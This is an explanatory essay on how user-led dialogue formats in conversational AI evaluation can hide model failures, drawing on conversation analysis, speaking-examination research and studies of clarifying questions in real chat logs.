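# How user-led dialogue formats hide model failures in conversational evaluation

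## Who steers a conversation, and what a test can miss

Conversational evaluation tests an AI model by having a user, either a person or a program playing one, hold a dialogue with it, which the user or a separate judge then scores. In most such tests the user picks the subject and asks the questions. *Conversational Information Seeking* (Zamani, Trippas and colleagues, 2023), a survey of search and question answering by dialogue, reports that in many benchmark datasets of the time the user asks and the system answers. People who oversee models by questioning them work in much the same way. It is an open question whether letting the user lead makes models look more competent or more agreeable than they are. It may also help a skilled questioner find faults that would stay hidden if the model led the conversation.

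In an invented case, a tenant tells a chatbot that she wants to move out and asks for a letter giving her landlord one month's notice. The model writes a polite, correctly dated letter with a line about returning the keys. She asks for a firmer tone and gets it. She asks how to protect her deposit, and the model suggests that she photograph every room and request an itemised list of any deductions. All of this is sound, and she gives the conversation five stars. However, her lease runs for a fixed term until August and has no clause that lets her leave early, so the letter does not end the lease and she still owes the rent. She did not know that the kind of lease mattered, and the model did not ask which kind she had.

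A reader would find no wrong sentence in the transcript. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites a finding by Herlihy and colleagues that GPT-4, released in 2023, tended to answer directly even when the request left out something it needed. Newer models may well ask for the missing information more often, but a test in which every request is complete cannot show whether they do.

### How people settle who speaks next

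The classic account of who gets to talk, and when, comes from conversation analysis, a branch of sociology that studies recordings of ordinary talk. In *A Simplest Systematics for the Organization of Turn-Taking for Conversation* (1974), Sacks, Schegloff and Jefferson wanted to explain how people mostly talk one at a time and change speakers, though nobody fixes the order, length or content of the turns beforehand. They proposed a short set of rules for turn allocation, the process that determines who speaks next. The rules apply wherever a turn could be complete, which may be the end of a sentence or of a single word.

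If the current speaker has picked someone to go next, for instance by asking them a question, that person alone has the right and the duty to speak. If the speaker has picked nobody, anyone may start, and whoever starts first gets the turn. If nobody starts, the current speaker may continue, in which case the same rules apply again at the next point where the turn could end.

The order of the rules matters because a speaker who wants to choose who talks next has to do it before the first point where the turn could end. After that, anyone may start talking. Only the rule about being picked requires anyone to talk; the others just allow it, which is why conversation can lapse. Sacks and colleagues include a transcript in which two people sit through silences of 14 and then 90 seconds, and neither has done anything wrong. But when a silence follows a question, it is treated as the silence of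 the person who was supposed to answer.

Questions have this force because they open a pair. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks describe adjacency pairs, which are two adjacent turns by different speakers in which the first calls for a second of a matching type. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for an acceptance or a refusal. What the second turn counts as also depends on the first. For example, "it runs until August" is an answer because it follows a question about the lease, not because of its wording.

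Schegloff and Sacks give a reason for pairing utterances, such as a question and its answer, that applies to the tenant's case. When people take turns talking, any turn can change the direction of the conversation, so something that isn't said next may never be said. A question is the most dependable way to get a particular thing said. If the model had asked about the lease, the tenant would very likely have disclosed the fact in the next message. Because the model didn't ask, the tenant had to volunteer it.

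Topic initiation, which means introducing a matter that the previous turn did not call for, is harder than it sounds. People tend to avoid it by holding back what they have to say until someone else's remark gives them a natural opening, which may never come. Schegloff and Sacks describe a meeting with the dean of Columbia University's engineering school that was held solely to air student complaints. No student raised one, and a student who attended explained to the student newspaper that "the conversation never got around to that."

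Repair is the work people do in conversation to fix a mishearing, a misunderstanding or a mistake. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks preferred this word to "correction" because much of the work involves no error, as when a speaker searches for a forgotten name. They also distinguish the person who starts a repair from the person who completes it. In one of their recordings, a speaker claims to be home by ten past one on certain days. The listener asks, "One ten?" and the speaker changes the time to two o'clock, explaining that the class ends at ten past one. The listener started this repair and the speaker completed it. Listeners mostly start a repair in the very next turn, so if they don't raise a problem then, they usually don't raise it later.

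They often do let it go by. Albert and de Ruiter (2018) explain in *Repair* that people do not stop to verify that they have understood each other, and carry on as long as no misunderstanding is visible. This habit is efficient, but it means that a smooth exchange, like the tenant's, is weak evidence of understanding.

### What a chat window settles in advance

Sacks and colleagues put ordinary conversation at one end of a range because the parties allocate turns one at a time. Formal debate is at the other end because its rules fix every turn in advance. A chaired meeting falls between them, since the chair speaks after each participant and uses those turns to choose who goes next. An interview also fixes the kind of turn each side takes, with one side asking questions and the other answering them.

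A plain chat window belongs well towards the debate end. Every message from the user hands the turn to the model, whether or not it contains a question. Strict alternation by itself is not very different from ordinary talk. Schegloff's *Sequencing in Conversational Openings* (1968) described the pattern of two-party conversation as "abab". But the window also removes the model's choice of when to speak. A friend who lets a remark pass can come back to it ten seconds later with "hang on, what sort of lease is it?", but once the model has finished its reply, it cannot add anything until the user writes again.

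The model still controls the length and content of its turn. It can end on a question, so nothing in the software stopped it from asking about the lease. But its usual position in the exchange discourages asking. It speaks second, after the user has opened a pair, and that position calls for an answer, often an agreeable one because of what conversation analysts call the preference for agreement. To ask, the model has to delay its answer and open a small pair inside the user's. People do this easily. Albert and de Ruiter reproduce a conversation in which Patricia asks Beth about a meal, and Beth checks that she means last night's dinner before answering.

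The roles of user and assistant are separated in training as well as on the screen. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) works with models whose later training used a template with one slot for the user and another for the assistant. It has these models fill the user's slot by writing the next message a person might send after a given question and reply. The idea is that good conversation requires some sense of what a reply will lead to, which scoring the reply alone does not directly measure.

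Endings change as well. People on the telephone lead up to a goodbye with "well" or "OK", and Schegloff and Sacks showed that these words give the other person a chance to raise anything not yet mentioned. In one 85-page transcript, the first such opening comes on page 20. A user who has what she wanted can close the tab without giving the model that chance. If she types "thanks" first, the model gets an opening, but a test that stops at the last substantive answer won't record how the model uses it.

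Other designs loosen these constraints. *Instruct-FD* (2026) tests whether full-duplex speech models, which can listen while they talk, follow instructions about when to yield the floor. In one recorded exchange, a user asks Gemini Live, Google's voice assistant, how to start a character sketch, then interrupts it with "wait, wait". The model stops and, about two and a half seconds after the user finishes, apologises and asks what's up. The timing is much freer than in a chat window, but the user still chose the subject and did the interrupting. Designers can also let a system open the conversation. Zamani and colleagues imagine one that asks a driver on the way home from a restaurant how the meal was, and they warn that such unprompted openings may annoy people and reduce their trust in the system.

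### Three formats

Research on dialogue systems has long classified conversations by who holds the initiative, and the same division works for evaluation. In a user-led format, the person opens the topics and asks the questions, and the model replies. The tenant's conversation was user-led. In a model-led format, the model must ask the questions or decide what comes next. Before drafting anything, for example, a housing-advice model might have to establish the type of lease, the end date and the names of everyone who signed it. In a mixed format, either side may take the lead or give it up. The tenant might ask for her letter, the model might ask whether the lease has a fixed end date, and she might find the clause and then ask about subletting.

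These are descriptions of exchanges, and all of them can happen in the same chat window. Hardy, Paranjape and Manning (2021), in *Effective Social Chatbot Strategies for Increasing User Initiative*, compare a shared lead to a cocktail party and a one-sided lead to a job interview, in which the interviewer sets every topic. In their account, most chatbots of the time were at one extreme or the other, with social bots leading throughout and task assistants waiting for orders. The survey *State-of-the-art in Open-domain Conversational AI* (2022) likewise compares question-answering systems to the interview, and adds that systems in which the lead passes back and forth are harder to build. An examiner-led speaking test is also like an interview, with the candidate in the role that the model has in a user-led chat.

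These formats overlap because a speaker can lead at more than one level. Hardy and colleagues draw on older work in which one speaker sets the overall task, such as making a reservation, while the other briefly takes the lead to ask what time. Zamani and colleagues list four levels of mixed initiative from Allen and colleagues (1999): a system may report something important unprompted, open a side exchange to clarify or correct, take charge of a fixed part of the task, or negotiate with the others over who should lead. If the system asks even one question to clarify what the user wants before answering, the exchange is no longer purely user-led. An evaluator who forbids such questions, or who ends the test at the first reply, has therefore chosen the user-led format, perhaps without meaning to.

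### What it would mean for the format to hide failures

Sacks and colleagues remarked in 1974 that all sorts of research relied on conversation and so used "an instrument whose effects are not known". The similar suspicion that user-led tests of AI models hide failures combines several claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

A test has a coverage gap when its format gives the model no occasion to show that it has or lacks an ability. If every question comes with all the facts necessary to answer it, a model that would have asked for a missing fact and a model that would have guessed can produce identical transcripts. This omission matters because requests for clarification can be common. In a study of people planning together that Zamani and colleagues cite from Allen and colleagues, clarification made up 27 per cent of interactions, more than any other type of mixed-initiative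 interaction. An evaluator can find coverage gaps without scores, by listing the abilities that matter in use and counting the test items on which each could come into play. The tenant's conversation had no coverage gap for asking, because the model had an occasion to ask. It did not ask, and a judge who had seen the lease could have marked it down.

Compression is a format's tendency to give similar scores to models that differ in ability. To detect it, an evaluator needs at least two models, some independent reason to think they differ, and scores from another format for comparison. If one model uncovers the missing fact in 80 out of 100 conversations and another in 40, but a user-led test with complete questions scores them 91 and 90, the test has reduced a large difference to one point.

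Inflation is the amount by which judged success exceeds verified success, meaning success checked against a known answer or outcome rather than the user's impression. The tenant's conversation is an example, since she gave it five stars but her rent continued. If 90 of 100 users believe the model solved their problem and it solved 70, inflation is 20 points. Measuring inflation requires both figures for the same conversations. Attributing it to the user-led format also requires measuring it under a different format, since people may be just as easily pleased by a model that interviews them.

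A format can have any one of these faults without the others. In the invented figures below, Model A is always the more capable model, and scores are percentages.

| Test | Requests that lack a needed fact | Model A: judged / verified | Model B: judged / verified | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums with every number supplied | 0 | 95 / 95 | 60 / 60 | Coverage gap |
| Easy requests whose omissions are obvious | 30 | 97 / 97 | 96 / 96 | Compression |
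| Requests whose omissions users overlook | 30 | 90 / 70 | 60 / 40 | Inflation |

The arithmetic problems rank the models correctly, and the answer key confirms every mark, but they don't test whether either model would ask for a missing number. The easy requests do give the models a chance to ask, and the marks are accurate, but both models do so well that the scores no longer show the difference between them. When users overlook omissions, they overrate both models by the same 20 points, which leaves the gap between the models unchanged but makes both scores too high.

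One fault can also cause another. A coverage gap causes compression when the models differ on the untested ability. Inflation causes it when users are more generous to the weaker model. For example, models with verified scores of 70 and 40 could receive judged scores of 90 and 88. An evaluator who sees only the judged scores would conclude that the two models are about equally good, and a larger sample of the same conversations would make that conclusion look firmer.

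## What speaking examinations show when the examiner leads

In a speaking examination, a foreign-language learner talks with an examiner who asks most of the questions, and somebody scores the learner's side. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about whether this arrangement can show how well someone converses. In 1989, Van Lier objected to test designers' frequent description of the interview as a conversation, because the examiner is trying to get the learner to produce language, whether or not the two have a successful conversation. His paper was theoretical, and it prompted other researchers to count who did what in recordings of the interviews.

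In 1992, Young and Milanovic studied the interview in the Cambridge First Certificate, a widely taken English examination. They borrowed an idea from social psychology, that what people say next depends partly on their own plans and partly on what the other person has just said. In a conversation, both people respond a good deal to each other, whereas in an interview the interviewer mostly follows a plan and the other person mostly responds. They counted the topics each party introduced and the share that the other party took up, which they called ratification. By this measure the interviews were lopsided, with the examiners planning and the candidates responding.

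### Who introduced the topics

*Simulating conversations in oral-proficiency assessment* (Kormos, 1999) extended the method to compare two tasks within one examination. Thirty learners took Hungary's intermediate state examination in English in 1992, after three years on the same intensive course. Each had an interview about everyday matters such as work and family. Kormos chose unscripted interviews to see whether they gave candidates more room to take the lead than the scripted ones others had studied. Later, each candidate acted out a scene with the examiner from a card written in Hungarian. On one card, the candidate had to phone a friend, suggest a film at a nearby cinema and try persuasion if the friend claimed to be busy.

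To code the recordings, Kormos first marked where one topic ended and the next began. She used eight signs, including words like "all right" and "so", a question from the examiner, a silence of more than about a second, and a change of pitch. She credited each topic to whoever introduced it, and treated it as ratified if the other party stayed on it for at least one main clause. She also counted interruptions and noted who opened and closed each conversation.

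| | Interviews: examiners | Interviews: candidates | Role-plays: examiners | Role-plays: candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topics introduced | 312 | 85 | 73 | 109 |
| Of these, taken up by the other party | 308 (99%) | 44 (52%) | 71 (97%) | 106 (97%) |
| Interruptions | 108 | 18 | 37 | 14 |
| Conversations opened | 30 | 0 | 13 | 17 |
| Words spoken | 7,276 | 10,448 | 4,603 | 5,506 |

In the interviews, candidates let only four of the examiners' topics drop, while about half of their own topics were dropped. One candidate was explaining how his company had bought and installed a new machine when the examiner broke in to say that she understood and asked whether he found his job interesting. Examiners thought that keeping control helped them find weaknesses. Some told Kormos that they took a change of subject as a sign that the candidate couldn't answer. Guidance from the examination board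 recommended moving on quickly, partly to stop candidates from reciting prepared material.

The candidates nevertheless spoke about 59 per cent of the words in the interviews. The amount of talk therefore does not show who is leading, and a model that answers every one-line question with four paragraphs may not be leading the conversation.

The role-plays were a little over half as long as the interviews, so the raw counts understate the change. Per hundred words, candidates introduced 0.50 topics in the interviews and 1.18 in the role-plays, while the examiners' rate fell from 1.82 to 0.73. Kormos did the coding herself, and people can disagree about where a topic ends, but only a great deal of disagreement would erase differences this large.

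This is good evidence of a coverage gap. The interview gave candidates almost no chance to open or close a conversation and few chances to change the subject, so an examiner could not have judged how well they did these things. However, the gap hid more competence than failure. According to the counts in Kormos's appendix, 24 of the 25 candidates who passed the examination introduced at least as many topics in the role-play as their cards required, while four of the five who failed introduced fewer. Even that contrast is uncertain, because two of those four had to play a shop assistant selling a washing machine, an unfamiliar task that no other candidate received.

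Candidates also mostly followed the instructions on their cards. About two-thirds introduced exactly the number of topics their cards required, and only six introduced more. When a card did not specify who should raise a subject, candidates usually left it to the examiner. No card included an instruction to refuse a topic, and candidates hardly ever did. The role-plays therefore show that most of these learners could introduce a topic when told to. Introducing one unprompted is a separate ability, and a test that merely permits it may not reveal it.

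### What happened to the scores

Kormos measured the opportunities each task gave candidates, not their conversational ability. The examination marked the two tasks separately, and candidates averaged 20.9 in the interview and 20.1 in the role-play, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But the marks mainly reflected fluency, accuracy and vocabulary, and Kormos warns against treating them as a measure of conversational ability. She also had no measure of how hard each task was, and the role-play always came after the interview, so tiredness may have contributed to the lower role-play marks.

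*Conversational Styles in Language Proficiency Interviews* (Young, 1995) compared 11 intermediate learners with 12 advanced ones in a regular sitting of the First Certificate interview. The advanced learners talked more and faster, elaborated more on their answers and, unlike the intermediate learners, could sustain a story. Yet the two groups introduced new topics about equally often and reacted in much the same way to the interviewers' topics. Young concluded that the interview may "obscure discourse differences between learners".

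The finding covers only how candidates handled topics, since the interview clearly separated the groups in other respects. It also concerns how people talked, not the marks they received. Young had no second format for comparison, so the two groups may have been alike in this ability. Kormos also notes that Young's Asian candidates tended to expect the interviewer to dominate, while the Europeans expected to help run the exchange. A candidate may therefore never change the subject out of politeness rather than lack of ability.

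An examiner-led test can distinguish people very well on the skills it tests. Seedhouse (2012), in *What kind of interaction receives high and low ratings*, studied recordings of the speaking test in IELTS, an English examination that many universities require of overseas applicants. The examiner introduces every topic with a question, usually a scripted one. Seedhouse compared 32 tests scored 8 or 9, the top of the scale, with 44 scored 5 or lower. High scorers answered the question and developed its topic coherently, with few breakdowns in understanding. One low scorer, asked about travelling more in the future, answered only "yeah".

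However, examiners sometimes stopped or corrected candidates who developed a topic beyond the question. When one candidate was asked where they came from, they said the Philippines and then began to describe a job in Thailand, and the examiner interrupted with an apology. Another was asked what kinds of public transport there were in Karachi and began talking about speeding buses, and the examiner pointed out that the question had not been about the problems. This evidence suggests that the test rewards people who answer well and stay within the question. Seedhouse could not confirm that examiners based their scores on these particular features, and he compared the two ends of the scale, which made differences easier to find.

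Repair is also unusual in these tests, in that examiners very rarely ask candidates to clarify what they have said. They only have to score an answer and do not need to reach an understanding with the candidate, so a misunderstanding that would come to light between colleagues can go unaddressed.

Candidates with the same score can still speak quite differently. Brown (2006), in *Candidate discourse in revised IELTS speaking test*, measured many features of candidates' speech and found wide variation within each score level and a lot of overlap between levels. One remedy is to score some interactional skills separately. Van Batenburg and colleagues (2016) found that separate ratings for negotiating meaning and for correcting misinterpretations added information about speakers, even though they correlated with the overall rating of interaction.

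### Easy and difficult interviewers

The closest thing to evidence of inflation comes from *Interviewer style and candidate performance in the IELTS oral interview* (Brown and Hill, 1998). In this study, 32 candidates each took an earlier version of the IELTS interview twice, with two different interviewers from a group of six. Four raters then scored every recording. Because the interviewers had candidates in common, a statistical model could separate the effects of the candidate's ability, the rater's harshness and the interviewer's difficulty on a score.

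The interviewers' difficulty ranged from 0.75 to −0.86 logits (log-odds units). In this kind of model, a gap of 1.61 logits means that the odds of receiving the higher of two adjacent scores were about five times as high with the easiest interviewer as with the hardest. The estimates are rough because there were only six interviewers, but a difference this large would be unlikely to arise by chance.

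Both interviewers tested a student from Malaysia, who scored about 0.8 of a band higher with the easier one on a scale from 0 to 9. The easier interviewer covered nine topics. She split a question about special festivals into smaller questions when the student answered only "oh, yeah". The harder interviewer covered two topics. He kept pressing a question about local architecture until the student, now confused, answered with the name of the Malay language. He then asked why the student had come to Australia, and "why not England or America?"

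Brown and Hill transcribed ten interviews by the two easiest and two hardest interviewers and found a similar contrast. The easier pair tended to ask simpler questions and change the subject more often. The harder pair interrupted, disagreed and asked for justifications, much as people do in ordinary conversation. Candidates appeared more competent the more an interview kept to plain questions and answers.

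The study cannot establish that an undemanding format inflated the scores, because nobody had an independent measure of how well the candidates spoke English. The easy interviewers may have made them look too good, or the hard ones may have made them look too bad. The hard interviewers also asked some very confusing questions, such as "how do you actually when speaking to the teacher how do you?", and stumbling over one does not necessarily reveal a weakness. The interviewer's true effect could also be larger than the scores suggest. Brown and Hill cite a 1993 study by Lumley and McNamara in which raters gave candidates higher marks when they thought the interviewer had established poor rapport, apparently to make up for it.

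All of these interviewers led the conversation, so the study compares different ways of leading. It suggests that the interviewer's persistence matters a great deal. An interviewer who asks an easy question and moves on will form a different impression of a candidate than one who asks "why?" three times.

Brown returned to the subject in 2003, closely analysing one candidate's interviews with two interviewers who had different styles. Seedhouse reports that four raters judged the candidate's ability differently in the two interviews. Brown argued for training interviewers and standardising what they did, and the designers of IELTS moved in that direction. Since 2001, examiners have been instructed to follow a script without deviation for much of the test.

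The revision that standardised the examiner made the test fairer between candidates but narrowed what it covered. The older interview had a phase in which candidates received a task card and had to question the examiner to get information or solve a problem. According to *Studies in Language Testing Volume 19*, which reprints Brown and Hill's study, this phase did not always draw a richer performance from candidates, and it made examiners vary in how much they said. The version introduced in 2001 consists of an interview, a short talk by the candidate and a discussion, with no phase set aside for the candidate to ask the questions.

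### Taking the examiner out of the lead

If an examiner's control makes candidates look better than they are, their scores should fall when the examiner gives up that control. In Kormos's role-plays, scores fell by 0.8 points, though the reasons remain unclear. Paired tests reduce the examiner's control further, because two candidates talk to each other and the examiner mostly listens. In a review of earlier work, Uludag and colleagues (2022) write that paired tasks distribute turns more evenly and produce a wider range of interactive behaviour than interviews do.

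In the best-known comparison, Brooks's *Interacting in Pairs in a Test of Oral Proficiency* (2009), eight pairs of students took both kinds of test and on average scored higher with another student than with an examiner. One explanation, given in the subtitle *Co-constructing a Better Performance*, is that the partners helped each other. A partner may supply a missing word or a half-finished idea to build on.

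These results don't consistently show that test takers score higher when an examiner leads. They also can't show which format's scores are more accurate, since higher marks in pairs might mean that interview scores are too low or that pair scores are too high. Only a separate check on ability could tell which. When someone else leads, that person also influences the test taker's performance. Son found that a partner's proficiency affected how many words test takers produced, but not their scores.

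### From candidates to chatbots

Some researchers doubt that a conversation can yield a score for one person. *Language Proficiency Interviews*, by He and Young, uses the term interactional competence for the ability to take part in a particular kind of talk. This includes knowing how speakers take turns, who may introduce a topic and how to signal that the talk is ending. In their view, the people talking build this competence together, and it belongs to that kind of talk, so it makes no sense to call one individual interactionally competent. The examiner's reactions help to produce what the learner says, so an interview does not simply sample an ability the learner already had.

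Taken literally, this would mean that neither a candidate nor a model could be scored alone. A model would have to be scored together with a particular user, in a particular activity. Brown and Hill's design suggests a less drastic conclusion. Their candidates met different interviewers, which let them estimate how much of a score came from the candidate and how much from the interviewer. But He and Young's warning about generalising still applies. Skill at answering an examiner's questions may be a poor predictor of how someone would do in a negotiation or a chat with a neighbour, and a model that answers well may not be good at finding out what a client needs.

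The coverage gap is the finding that transfers most easily from examinations to AI evaluation. If one party opens all the topics, the transcript cannot show whether the other party, a nervous Hungarian learner or a language model, would have opened any. The lesson of the role-play cards probably transfers too. Lifting a ban on questions permits the model to ask them, but to learn whether it can, the evaluator needs a task that cannot go well unless the model asks questions.

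Kormos's examiners spoke near-native English and could hear candidates' mistakes, and a second examiner, who was not leading the talk, gave the marks. A chatbot's user, by contrast, is often asking because she does not know the answer, and she may also be the one who rates the conversation. The tenant who gave five stars to a letter that did not end her lease could not have noticed the mistake. Examination research is therefore little help in understanding the most worrying way that ratings become inflated, which is when the person leading does not know enough to notice a failure.

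Speaking examinations also have a different purpose from conversations with an assistant. Nobody in the Hungarian examination needed to get to the cinema, and Kormos treated an even split of topics as a good sign because it resembled a conversation between equals. Few people want that from an assistant. A model that changed the subject as often as its user did would be exhausting, and the tenant needed the model to raise only one topic, the type of lease. If we only counted topics, a model that raised just the type of lease would score lower than one that raised five useless topics.

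Finally, the candidates had their own reasons for holding back. Their English was limited, and the examiner was helping to decide whether they would get a certificate. A model's reticence has other causes, including its training, and a user who sees a good question from the model has good reason to answer it. Evaluators therefore can't use the Hungarian figures to estimate how often models introduce topics or how often users take them up. They have to code chat transcripts to find out.

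## Measuring who leads in a chat transcript

An evaluator can measure who leads a chat by counting how often each participant raises a topic, asks a question or starts a repair. The procedure below adapts Kormos's coding of examination interviews to text, which has no pauses or changes of pitch to show where a topic ends.

### Coding a conversation

The coder first splits the transcript by task, since people often use one chat for several unrelated tasks. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (2026) examined 67 conversations that included shopping. The user wrote at least twice in 23 of them, but wrote again about the purchase in only 18.

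Within each task, the coder uses Kormos's one-clause test to mark every new topic, who introduced it and whether the other party took it up. An answer to a question does not start a new topic, even if it contains surprising news, because the questioner prompted it.

Speakers ask clarifying questions to settle what the other party wants before answering, and follow-up questions to learn more about something already said. Researchers disagree about whether a follow-up counts as leading. *Understanding LLM Intervention Explanations in Multi-Party Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) classes it as a response because it continues an existing topic, while other studies treat it as taking the initiative. Reporting follow-ups separately from topics is safest.

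The coder records who started each repair and whether it succeeded. The outcome is worth recording because, in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), the AI often failed to clear up a confusion even after its human partner asked it to.

A message may need several labels, since a model can answer a question and raise a new topic in the same reply. For each label, the coder then counts how many times it was given to each speaker and divides that count by the total for both to get the speaker's share. At least two people should code a sample independently, so that readers can see how much the shares depend on one person's judgement.

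### A worked example

Suppose the tenant takes her request for a letter to a different model. The coding sheet might look like this.

| Message | Words | What happens | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, tenant | 13 | Requests a letter giving one month's notice | Opens topic A (the letter) |
| 2, model | 10 | Asks whether the lease has a fixed end date | Takes up A; clarifying question |
| 3, tenant | 4 | Replies that it runs until August | Answer |
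| 4, model | 160 | Explains that notice will not end the lease, drafts a request for early release and suggests finding a replacement tenant | Opens topic B (a replacement) |
| 5, tenant | 11 | Says that she meant August next year | Starts a repair; drops B |
| 6, model | 130 | Corrects the draft and asks whether she needs anything else | Completes the repair; closing offer |
| 7, tenant | 8 | Asks how to protect her deposit | Opens topic C (the deposit) |
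| 8, model | 190 | Gives advice on the deposit and mentions that she will have to close her energy account | Takes up C; opens topic D (energy) |
| 9, tenant | 14 | Asks what the energy supplier will want to know | Takes up D; follow-up |
| 10, model | 60 | Lists the details and asks whether to draft an email to the supplier | Closing offer |

The totals are as follows.

| | Tenant | Model | Model's share |
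|---|---|---|---|
| Topics opened | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Topics opened and taken up | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Clarifying questions | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| Follow-ups | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Repairs started | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Words | 50 | 550 | 92% |

This is a mixed format. The model opened as many topics as the tenant did, though she ignored one of the model's. Its ten-word question about the lease was the most useful thing it did, but a pointless question would have counted the same, so the evaluator also needs to read the questions.

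### How the counts can mislead

A coder who works with broader topics might decide that the whole conversation was about moving out. The tenant opened that single topic, so the model's share falls from 50 per cent to zero. Experts differ by about this much. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) cites two descriptions of Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls that last about six minutes on average. One puts the number of topics per call at one or two, while the other, based on 215 of the calls, puts the average at about eight. Coders should therefore write down their rule for topic boundaries before they start, and calculate the shares with both broad and narrow topics. If one model has the larger share with narrow topics and another has it with broad ones, the evaluator can't say which model leads more.

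Counting polite closing offers as new topics can distort the count in the other direction. The model ended two messages with an offer, and including both would raise its share to four out of six, or 67 per cent. But "anything else?" introduces no topic, and the offer about the email belongs to a topic already open. An offer should count as a new topic only if it names a matter that has not come up. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a set of tests for undesirable behaviour in assistants, makes a similar distinction by having its AI judge look for invitations to return that are unconnected with a concrete task.

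People also make empty offers. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) studied pairs of people building structures in Minecraft, with one giving instructions and the other placing the blocks. When builders finished a step, they often asked "like this?", which looks like a request for clarification but mostly meant that they were ready for the next instruction.

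Producing 92 per cent of the words does not show that the model led, just as producing 59 per cent did not show that the examination candidates led. If a reply contains more than the tenant requested, the coder can label the extra material separately, but should count it as a topic only if it introduces a new matter.

### What real chat logs show

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of this kind. "Grounding" is the linguists' term for the work people do to make sure they understand each other. The study used 55,344 conversations from WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and 13,100 from Microsoft's Bing Chat, which also ran on OpenAI's models. It compared these with 490 conversations from MultiWOZ, in which one person asks for help with tasks such as booking a hotel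 and another plays the assistant.

Shaikh and colleagues labelled each message by what it did for mutual understanding, rather than by topic. Some labels cover progress, such as acknowledging a message, asking a follow-up or making the expected next move. The labels for doubt are clarifying and "overresponding", which means giving more than the other party reasonably asked for. The rest cover trouble, such as correcting a misunderstanding, rewording a request or abandoning the chat to start again.

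GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, assigned the labels. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 30 conversations containing 108 messages. At first they often disagreed, especially over whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up. After discussing the cases and labelling them again, they reached an average Cohen's kappa of 0.71. Kappa is 0 when coders agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Because the coders had discussed the cases, 0.71 is probably higher than two strangers with the same instructions would achieve.

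The model had an average F1 score of 0.75 against the researchers' final labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a classifier misses real cases or applies a label wrongly. The score was 0.80 for follow-ups but 0.67 for clarifications, and the check included only seven clarifications. The clarification rates below are therefore less certain than the size of the logs suggests.

| | Assistant is a language model | Assistant is a person (MultiWOZ) |
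|---|---|---|
| User turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| User follow-ups for each assistant follow-up | 15.6 | 1.7 |
| User turns that repair or reword | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |

According to the study's summary, language models were three times less likely to initiate clarification than humans, who in this comparison were the models' own users. People who played the assistant in MultiWOZ clarified in 2 per cent of their turns, the same rate as the models. So the logs don't show that the models clarified less than a person in their position would have. The gaps in follow-ups and repairs are much larger and better support the view that these chats were lopsided. Even so, Shaikh and colleagues warn that the tasks differ in ways that make direct comparison difficult, and a hotel booking leaves less to misunderstand than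 a request for a cover letter.

A rate per turn can also make clarification look rarer than it is. Madge and colleagues report that clarifying questions made up 3.1 per cent of utterances in the Minecraft conversations, yet 77 per cent of the conversations contained at least one. The share of conversations that contain a needed question better shows an evaluator whether a model asks when it needs to.

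Some failures are visible only when a user's conversations are read together. Among WildChat users with more than one conversation, 10.7 per cent of sessions opened with the user correcting or rewording a request they had made in the previous 30 minutes. The abandoned conversation may look fine to a coder, since the user just stopped writing. To find these restarts, an evaluator needs logs that link each user's sessions.

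In WildChat, the chance that a user's turn was a repair or rewording rose from 12 per cent at the start of a conversation to 30 per cent right after another repair or rewording. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, but some requests are also hard enough to go badly throughout.

### A benchmark built from the logs

Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages, from the WildChat logs. They first trained a model to predict, from the opening message alone, whether the user's next message would be a follow-up, a repair, a clarification or none of these. This is difficult because the model is not given the assistant's reply, and its average score was 0.61, where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect ranking gets 1. They then kept only the messages whose outcome the model had predicted correctly and chose the ones with the most confident predictions.

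Each message has a preferred kind of reply, which depends on what the user did next. If the user then asked a follow-up, the assistant should have offered one first. If the user had to repair or clarify something, the assistant should have asked a clarifying question. Messages in this group include "I need to remove a heart" and code with no instructions. If the user did neither, the assistant should have just answered.

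The seven models tested averaged 23 per cent, and the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 27. They were right on 96 per cent of the messages that needed only an answer and on about 2 per cent of the rest. Since 139 of the 578 test messages needed only an answer, a program that never asked anything would score 24 per cent. The overall scores are therefore almost no help in judging which of these models is better at asking. When the researchers used their predictor to decide when to tell Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, to ask a question, its score rose to 54 per cent.

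RIFTS is an imperfect standard of good behaviour because its correct answers depend on what users did after reading replies from older OpenAI models. For example, it classes "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing a clarifying question, but many people would be content with a list of common causes, so a model could lose marks for a helpful answer.

### Do newer models ask more?

All the models in these logs came out before 2025, and later measurements differ on how much has changed. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 500 questions that each lacked something crucial. An AI judge started each reply at ten points and deducted points for faults, including four if the model's questions missed the most important gap. Twelve older models scored under 10 per cent, while GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 scored between 62 and 81 per cent. This suggests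 a large improvement in 2025.

A year later, Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* that models rarely asked questions when requests were vague. They removed information from 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant, so that a request to summarise an article in five bullet points might become "Help me work on this article". On the vaguest versions, GPT-5.4 asked a question in 10.8 per cent of cases, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 8.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 3.6.

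Zhang and colleagues classified each first reply as either asking or answering, so a reply that gives a provisional answer and then checks an assumption fits neither category well. Sturgeon and colleagues left a crucial detail out of every question, which gives a model more reason to ask. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 67 per cent on their test, but almost any addition to the question, such as a word limit for the answer, lowered its score.

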